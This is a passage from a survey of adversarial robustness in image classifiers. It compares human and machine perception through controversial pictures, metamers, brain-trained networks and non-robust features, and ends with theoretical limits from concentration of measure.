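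These near-chance scores partly result from the experiment's design. The two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, so each participant's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, however good they are.

The split between the four classifiers could still have been uneven. If one had matched people as well as other participants did, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The researchers confirmed this by simulating the human answers from one classifier's own probabilities, and that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The even split in the real data means that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others, but it does not measure how far they all are from people.

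The search also puts the classifiers at a disadvantage, because it looks for pictures that particular classifiers get wrong, and nobody ran a similar search against any participant.

The 17 further classifiers are a fairer test because they were not used in the search. The researchers took them from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard and left out close relatives of the original four. Each agreed with participants between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time. Excluding chance matches, the average classifier shares about 35% of its answers with a participant, while two participants share about 63%.

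This gap is good evidence that today's robust classifiers sort pictures differently from people. It would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pictures that robust classifiers disagree about. They also didn't test ordinary classifiers, so we can't tell from the study whether adversarial training had narrowed the gap. Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. But with so few models, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant, so a modest link remains possible.

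### Pictures that a network treats as the same

A search for inputs on which two classifiers disagree won't find mistakes that both make. Another kind of test uses one network at a time and searches for changes to an input that affect people's judgments but not the network's response.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, borrowed an idea from the study of colour vision, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. To make a model metamer, they recorded the values a network computed at one layer for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until the network computed nearly the same values for it. All later layers then nearly matched too, and the network gave the new picture the photograph's label.

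People tried to sort these metamers into 16 categories. For all ten ordinary vision networks in the main experiments, they recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers than from earlier ones. They did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result, with metamers that sounded like noise to people.

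These failures resemble the invariance-based examples that Tramèr and colleagues made from handwritten digits, except that the size of the change is not limited. Adversarial training still helped, although it targets the opposite mistake. People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained vision networks more often than those of ordinary ones, while training on random noise of the same size did not help. For every network, however, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures.

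Models with higher robustness scores did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this was mostly due to the overall difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. People recognised the metamers of one far more often, apparently because its design avoids the distortions networks introduce when they shrink an image between layers.

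Other networks usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers too, so much of what a network is insensitive to is specific to that network. This fits the results for controversial pictures, where the four classifiers agreed with people more often on pictures aimed at other models.

Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. A program that returned its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph. Failing is more informative, since it means the network discards something people need to recognise the object.

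A metamer only has to match the original picture at one layer, and may end up close to it. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference picture at one layer while keeping the network's score for a class, such as "cup", nearly the same. When they maximised the difference in pixels for an adversarially trained network, the average L2 distance from the reference was 271, about twice the distance between two unrelated photographs. The class score fell by 34% on average, so the network's response was similar but not identical.

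Twenty-five people then sorted pictures made in this way into 12 categories. They recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the ordinary network's, but the gap shrank as the search moved to deeper layers, because the robust network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Changes at deeper layers tend to affect properties such as an object's pose, while changes to pixels mostly affect brightness and contrast. Adversarial training with an L2 budget therefore seems to improve agreement with people more for simple visual changes than for complex ones. A network trained with an L-infinity budget did not show this decline, though that result comes from other networks' answers, not people's.

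In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) apply a similar search directly to people. They alter a photograph in directions taken from a robust network and use each participant's answers to find how large a change must be before the participant notices it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early-layer features than to changes in its late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well in early visual processing, which seems to conflict with the findings of Tausani and colleagues. But noticing any difference between two pictures is a different task from naming the object in one, and a network could match people better on one than on the other.

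### Whether human-like models are harder to attack

Even if robustness doesn't guarantee human-like answers, human-like models might still be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this on 118 image classifiers. It compared each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack with its scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library for comparing models with biological vision.

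The average scores were weak predictors of robust accuracy. Similarity to recordings from the visual areas of primate brains explained at most 13% of its variation. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant relationship with robust accuracy at the two larger ones. Performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising low-contrast pictures, explained the most, up to 27%.

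Some individual benchmarks, especially those concerned with texture and shape, predicted robustness much better than the averages did. For example, models that relied more on an object's shape than on its surface texture tended to be more robust. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the larger budgets. Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, so a few may look meaningful by chance.

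Their largest budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. They kept the budgets small so the scores would vary instead of all falling to zero. The results therefore compare mostly fragile models, and a link might look different among models that withstand the standard attack.

Recordings from monkeys also give little reason to expect a close link. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) combined the responses of about 100 neurons in each of two monkeys in the way that best separated two classes of picture, such as cars and boats. The combined response placed each picture at a position between the two classes. They did the same with the internal values of neural networks and measured how well the positions matched, picture by picture.

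The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation was 0.29 between monkeys and ordinary networks, and 0.27 between monkeys and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other, so they had converged on a similar way of separating the classes, but it differed from the monkeys' way. Two monkeys are a small sample, and monkeys may not sort boats and cars as people do.

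### Comparing mistakes on distorted pictures

Distorted pictures are another way to test classifiers beyond the norm ball. People outperformed machines on them for years, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that the best models matched or outperformed the best people. Common distortions such as blur and noise now appear in the web pictures used for training, so Li and colleagues designed six unusual ones, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering the object with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory.

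Equal accuracy can hide very different mistakes, so researchers also measure whether people and machines fail on the same pictures. The usual measure is error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually match on 84%, κ is 0.5.

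Qian and colleagues warn that differences in accuracy distort this measure. Suppose one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Even if the second fails on every picture that the first gets wrong, κ can't exceed 0.15. A low value may therefore mean only that one observer is much more accurate.

Difficulty also affects which models look most human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed existing data after grouping distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy and excluding the most severe group, where people were guessing. Models that connect pictures and words, such as CLIP, made the most human-like mistakes overall. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers when the distortion was moderate, but the order reversed when it was severe. No model matched people as closely as people matched each other at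 either level.

People and networks also differ in the direction of their mistakes. A network may label many breeds of dog "Labrador" but rarely give a Labrador another label. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured this kind of imbalance for 16 classes under 12 kinds of distortion. People had an imbalance in 71% of class pairs, averaging about 4 percentage points. Networks had one in only 54% of pairs, but it averaged about 14 points because their wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes. Training on distorted pictures reduced some networks' overall imbalance to about the human level but didn't reproduce the human pattern. That training used noise and other distortions rather than adversarial attacks, so adversarial training might have a different effect.

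### What to run besides a robustness benchmark

Josh McDermott, who co-wrote the metamer study, told MIT News that the metamer test should become "part of a battery of tests" for evaluating models. For a classifier meant to match human robustness, the most useful addition is probably a search for controversial pictures. The tester should compare the classifier with several others of different designs and show people the resulting pictures without a time limit. Participants should be able to answer "neither", so that meaningless pictures don't count as evidence for either model.

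The tester should report how often the classifier agrees with people, separately for pictures aimed at the classifier and pictures aimed only at other models, alongside how often people agree with each other on the same pictures. Collecting the human answers is cheap, since the November 2026 study recruited 64 people, including four whose answers it excluded, for about 20 minutes each at $12 an hour, or roughly $256 in total.

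Metamers from the later layers can then show whether the classifier ignores features that people rely on. Making them requires access to the network's internal values. A tester who can see only the class scores can instead use the search by Tausani and colleagues and measure the difference in pixels.

Distorted pictures are worth adding at several levels of difficulty. Reporting accuracy next to error consistency lets readers see whether a classifier differs from people in skill or in the kind of mistakes it makes. The tester still needs the ordinary robustness benchmark, because a classifier could agree with people on every controversial or distorted picture and still change its answer when an attacker makes a change too small for anyone to see.

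## Explaining why machines fail where people do not

The linear account explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why a trained network relies on patterns that people ignore. It may rely on them because they help it predict the labels. Training adjusts the network's weights only to match the labels, so a faint pattern that tends to occur in pictures of cats is as useful as ears or whiskers. If this is right, adversarial examples come from a difference between human and machine perception, and removing defects from the network won't be enough to stop them.

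### Patterns that predict the label and that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise enough to test. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,$$

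and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

Suppose a feature averages +0.1 on cats and −0.1 on dogs, which helps a classifier on ordinary pictures. If an attacker can shift the feature by 0.3 on any picture, its average agreement with the label under attack falls to 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust.

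To find out whether real photographs contain them, the researchers trained an ordinary network, then altered each of its training pictures slightly until the network assigned it to a different, chosen class. They relabelled each picture with that class, so a picture that people see as a dog might now carry the label "frog". They then trained a second network from scratch on only these relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

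| Training pictures for the second network | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where every dog is labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network that learned from what people see would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero. The second network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Only the perturbation connects the altered dogs with real frogs, so it must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

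This would also explain why attacks designed for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design.

They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a partly robust network. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the network kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3/255, against 3.7% for one trained on the original pictures. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Changing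 the data can therefore add some robustness, but much less than training against attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had again learned fragile features from the supposedly robust pictures.

### What the relabelled pictures teach

The relabelling result has held up. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. The debate is about what the second network learned.

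The classifier might have learned from ordinary visible features. An attack can add a faint trace of a frog's visible features to a picture of a dog, though it can't remove the dog. When the new labels are random, the visible dog doesn't help predict the label, so even a faint trace of the frog is informative. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten simple features that small attacks provably can't overturn. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with random classes, so visible features explain a good part of that result. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger.) With fixed classes, the same classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result with fixed classes remains good evidence for features that people don't use.

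Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggests another explanation, that the second network simply copied the first. It compares the experiment to distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a copy of useless features would also have been useless on new photographs. Their reply is convincing because copying explains how the patterns reached the second network but not why they work on unaltered photographs.

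Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A network trained on the attacked pictures with shifted labels, such as "frog" for a dog, scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test pictures. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, because it had learned from the visible objects rather than from the attacks.

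Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised almost all the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

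In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted these results and said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, so removing the defects would not be enough. They also said that their second network had learned the hidden patterns better than the visible ones. This result seems to depend on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks, the hidden patterns scored higher than the visible ones under an L2 budget (33.2% to 27.3%) but lower under an L-infinity budget (23.7% to 40.4%).

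### How many failures come from defects

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of failure is. For each successful attack on a network, they gave the original and altered pictures to four other networks with the same design and training but different random starts. The average answer of the four should change if the attack altered a pattern that networks generally learn from the data, and stay almost the same if it exploited a defect in the attacked network alone. A score of 1 means the average answer changed as much as it does between two ordinary pictures from the two classes.

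For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.1, which suggests a defect. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget. So defects matter most for the smallest changes, and almost all of an ordinary network's failures on the standard test involve patterns that other networks share.

Failures due to defects are also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues searched for such failures and then applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, the network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary attacks.

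Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them, removed many of the defects. At 3/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. But robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and at 8/255 it stayed below 1%. Engstrom and colleagues would predict this, because the features that the network shared with other networks were as easy to change as before.

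### How different these features are from human ones

A pattern can help a network predict an object's label but carry little other information about the object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture or removing noise. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, trained networks on each, and fitted a simple classifier to what the networks had learned. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures.

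In the worst of four training methods, the robust CIFAR-10 pictures gave 79.1% of natural accuracy and the non-robust ones gave 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The test somewhat favours that conclusion, because they made both sets of pictures using networks trained with labels. Networks trained in other ways might have their own non-robust features, which these pictures wouldn't contain. They also found that attacks rarely carry over from one kind of training to another, which would fit either their conclusion or the possibility that each kind of training has its own non-robust features.

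The hidden patterns may also be close to features people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of such features, like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Whiskers are a sensible clue, but a network that gives heavy weight to a few pixels of whisker is easy to fool. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations slightly biased people's choices even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, which also suggests that people pick up some of these patterns but give them little weight.

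A rival explanation is that these failures come from how networks store features. A layer with 512 values can represent more than 512 features if it assigns each one a direction in the space of those values, but the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 values. In natural pictures, only a few features are active at once, so they interfere little. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features that each overlap a little with the target, and the overlaps add up.

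Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 values. With more superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one pair of networks the robust one had about half as much interference between features. Nobody knows how to control superposition directly in a full image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could show only, with an indirect measure, that adversarial training appears to reduce it there. They argue that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of useful features. A second network could learn from those mixtures only if its own features overlapped in a similar way.

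### Texture, shape and fine detail

People and networks also differ in how much they rely on shape and texture. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and ask what each picture shows. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the outline, out of all answers that match either the outline or the surface. People score about 96%. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet mostly follow the texture. By 2023 a much larger network, the 22-billion-weight ViT-22B, had reached 87%, so most of the gap on this test had closed.

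That does not mean the gap in robustness also closed. The test measures which of two plainly visible cues a classifier follows, and it doesn't involve searching for small changes that would fool the classifier. Hoak and colleagues found that networks that rely more on shape tend to be more robust, but this correlation can't show that shape bias causes robustness.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They split pictures into bands by spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles across the image, which is low for coarse shapes and high for fine texture. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept the structure of one band and scrambled the rest so that the network would learn to rely on that band.

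Networks biased towards coarse structure were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Shao and colleagues also tried the band between 28 and 56 cycles per image, because earlier research had found that noise there badly disrupts human recognition while noise elsewhere has little effect. Networks biased towards this band became less robust, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further. A check confirmed that they had learned to rely on the band. Relying on the same frequencies as people is apparently not enough to give a network human robustness, perhaps because the network still extracts different information from those frequencies.

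### How many pictures count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues approach the difference by looking at every picture that a network would accept as a member of a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all possible pictures to which it gives that class with probability above 0.9:

$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

*D* is the number of values in a picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the class exceeds 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times for each class, then measure how the resulting pictures vary.

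Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 10 if ten directions vary equally and the others don't vary at all, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. The table gives typical values for a single class.

| Pictures | Values per picture | Participation ratio |
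|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | About 10 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | About 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | Over 130,000 |

A second method estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples. It gives about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. CLIP gives similar results, with a participation ratio above 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

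Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the pictures accepted as "cat" extend in almost every direction, then any picture of a dog must be close to one of them. If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from random pictures, and both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced samples that people could recognise, including a deer from a manifold with a participation ratio of 80. Most other samples looked like noise.

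### What the distance formula can explain

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model in which the manifold is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

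where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, its radii along the principal directions. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average squared amount of 1/6, so two random pictures are at a squared distance of *D*/6, or 512. The ellipsoid has no extent in *D* − *d* of the directions, and each of them contributes its full 1/6. In the remaining *d* directions, the picture typically lies $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

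In the paper's example, the semi-axes range evenly from 6 to 30, so $R_{\text{eff}}$ is about 19.3. For *d* = 10 the formula gives a squared distance of about 510. For *d* = 3,072 it gives

$$(22.6-19.3)^2\approx 11.$$

Salvatore and colleagues quote about 50 for this case. The difference comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, close to their value.

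The model therefore supports the claim that higher dimension brings the manifold closer, but the manifold is still too far away to explain attacks. A squared distance of 52 is a distance of 7.2, while an attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.74. The model also suggests that robust networks have little to gain from lower dimension. Reducing it from 250 to 10 would raise the squared distance only from about 470 to 510, yet attacks still succeed against the best networks on about a quarter of test pictures. Either the shape of the real manifolds matters a great deal, or dimension is not the main reason these failures remain.

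### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The figure of 3,060 largely reflects where the search began. A million pictures of random noise, sampled in the same way, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. (It falls slightly short of 3,072 because a finite sample makes equal variances look unequal.) An ordinary network is so easily fooled that the search stops almost where it starts, and the samples keep the spread of the starting noise. The network does accept these pictures, which is a striking failure, but the ratio would be about the same whether they belonged to one solid region or to a million separate pockets.

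The same reasoning weakens the claim that high dimension causes fragility. With a robust network, the search has to go further and make more systematic changes, which makes the samples more alike and lowers the ratio. Dimension, distance and robust accuracy could then be correlated because all three depend on how easily a gradient search can change the network's answer. The correlation across 18 networks fits both explanations equally well.

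The human side of the comparison uses only natural photographs, although people also recognise cats in other pictures, such as cartoons, sketches and badly distorted images. Strictly speaking, the set of images that people recognise as cats has as many dimensions as the machine's set, because a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people after a tiny change in any of its 3,072 values.

The participation ratio is less sensitive to this problem because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. Doubling the total variance of CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise would raise the ratio only from 10 to about 40. So including noisy photographs would not close the gap, even if people could still name everything in them.

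A fair comparison would start from noise and search for pictures that a person confidently calls a cat. The closest test so far is the control experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which people usually picked the intended category for noise altered using a robust network. They had to choose one of nine categories, so many may have had little confidence in their answers. Still, the result suggests that the pictures people would accept as an animal extend well beyond natural photographs, though no one knows how far.

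The CIFAR-10 classifiers also had to pick one of ten labels, since they had no "none of these" option. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP has no fixed list of labels and also accepts noise-like pictures as matches.

### Training networks on brain recordings

If a difference in perception causes these failures, making a network process pictures more like a brain should reduce them. Shao and colleagues studied networks trained both to classify photographs and to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Each network matched one of seven areas along the ventral visual stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. Networks matched to later areas withstood attacks better than those matched to earlier ones.

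Two controls provide good evidence that the content of the recordings matters. The researchers replaced the recordings with random signals in one control and paired real recordings with the wrong pictures in the other. Networks trained with correctly matched recordings were more robust than either set of control networks, so the benefit does not come just from giving the network a second task or adding noise to its training.

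The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Shao and colleagues measure robustness by the area under a curve of accuracy against attack size, using projected gradient descent attacks on 50 ImageNet classes. Leaderboards report accuracy under AutoAttack at a single attack size, so the gains can't be compared directly with those of adversarially trained networks.

The matched networks also show that correlations in this field can mislead. The networks that gained more robustness also relied more on the band between 28 and 56 cycles that matters most to human recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But training networks directly to rely on that band made them less robust. Greater reliance on the band seems to be a side effect of learning from brain responses.

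Recordings from monkeys have given weaker results. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026, *Monkey upload*) matched three stages of a small network to recordings from three visual areas of macaques (V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex). They tested the network on 19 ordinary distortions, such as blur and compression, but not on adversarial attacks. Depending on the matching method, the network became significantly more robust to four, two or none of the distortions. With the method that helped on two, randomising the recordings made no difference. They also cite earlier studies in which noise with similar statistics worked about as well as real recordings from V1.

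The human experiment is the best evidence so far that more brain-like processing can cause some robustness. But it does not show that robust networks have to be brain-like. Adversarial training gives large gains in robustness, yet Qian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks matched monkey responses no better than ordinary ones.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from how brain responses arrange pictures. Earlier work found that the matched networks group pictures of each class more tightly and separate the classes more cleanly. These networks could help test the geometric account, because they became more robust without training against attacks. If high dimension causes fragility, then of two networks that are equally easy to push away from noise, the one with lower dimension should be more robust. Comparing matched networks with adversarially trained ones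 at equal distances from the starting noise would show whether dimension predicts anything that distance does not.

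## Whether a classifier without failures can exist and be learned

The explanations so far concern networks that researchers have already trained. They leave open whether any classifier could avoid these failures. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
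2. A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A reasonable amount of data would identify it, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Researchers have not found the right method yet.

Theorists have constructed tasks that fit each of the first three. The relevant question is whether recognising objects in photographs resembles any of those tasks.

### Why most inputs can lie close to an error

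The argument that no robust classifier exists relies on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In these distributions, most points lie close to any set that holds even a small share of the probability. The inputs a classifier gets wrong can form such a set, in which case most inputs lie close to one it gets wrong.

The normal distribution gives the clearest example. Suppose each input has 3,072 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length √3072, or about 55, and two typical inputs are about 78 apart. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of inputs, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that the share of inputs within an L2 distance *r* of an error is at least

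$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r\big).$$

This reaches one half when *r* equals $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs, that distance is 2.33.

| Error rate | Distance within which at least half of inputs have an error | As a share of a typical input's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 13% |

These distances are for the best case, in which all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that no other arrangement of the same number of errors is more robust. Only an input's position along one direction matters in this case, and its standard deviation is 1 however many dimensions there are. Adding dimensions therefore makes the inputs longer without moving the errors further away. A random change of length 2.33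 would move an input only about 0.04 towards the boundary, so random testing would rarely reveal how close the boundary is.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested whether trained networks come close to such a limit. Each input had 500 values and lay on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million inputs to classify which sphere each lay on made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent, restricted to the inner sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random inputs on it. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

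On a sphere of radius 1, the distances in the Gaussian example shrink by a factor of √*n*. For a network with one error in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about 5.2/√500, or 0.23. The trained network's average distance was not far below this maximum.

But the limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and this task can be solved without any. A classifier that measures an input's length and divides the two classes at 1.15 doesn't fail under any change smaller than 0.15.

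### Limits that apply to perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that holds even for classifiers that make no ordinary errors. They treat pictures as points in a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Let *U* be the highest probability density of a class, where uniform random noise has density 1, and suppose that the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the cube. For a random picture from the class, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong or changes its answer after some change of L2 size at most ε is at least

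$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form and corrects a slip in the original statement. If *U* is 1, a change of size 1 is enough for more than 99% of pictures.

Even a perfect classifier is subject to this limit because the theorem uses the constant-in-the-ball definition. If two classes each fill half the cube, nearly every picture lies close to the boundary between them. A classifier that correctly changes its answer at that boundary fails under this definition, but not under a human-referenced one.

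Dohmatob (2019), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, returns to classifiers that make some errors and covers a wide family of distributions, including the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on a sphere. If σ is the natural noise within a class, attacks succeed with high probability once they exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)},$$

which is 3.03 for σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%.

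Dohmatob also states a much smaller critical distance for L-infinity changes, which shrinks as the number of values grows, but this can't hold for every classifier. If a classifier errs only when one particular value falls below −2.33, an attacker typically has to move that value by about 2.33, however many other values they can change. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove that for a given error rate, this kind of classifier is the most robust to L-infinity attacks on independent normal values.

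The choice of norm therefore makes a large difference to how robust a classifier can be. Suppose the pixel values of a small photograph were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is about 0.13 standard deviations, so the best classifier with a 1% error rate would fail on only 1.4% of pictures under attack. An L2 budget of 0.5 is two standard deviations, so the best such classifier would fail on 37%.

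### Whether photographs are spread out enough

Real photographs don't behave like independent normal values. The leading CIFAR-10 model for an L2 budget of 0.5 misclassifies 4.49% of unaltered pictures. If the values were independent and normal, as in the last example, any classifier with that error rate would fail on at least 62% of pictures under attack. AutoAttack makes this model fail on about 13%. AutoAttack may be missing most of the failures, but it's more plausible that the assumption doesn't hold for photographs.

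Neighbouring pixels are similar, so images vary far more in some directions than in others. A classifier could put its errors far out along a direction of high variation, where an attacker would have to make a large change to reach them. Gilmer and colleagues found such a set of errors for MNIST. It contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

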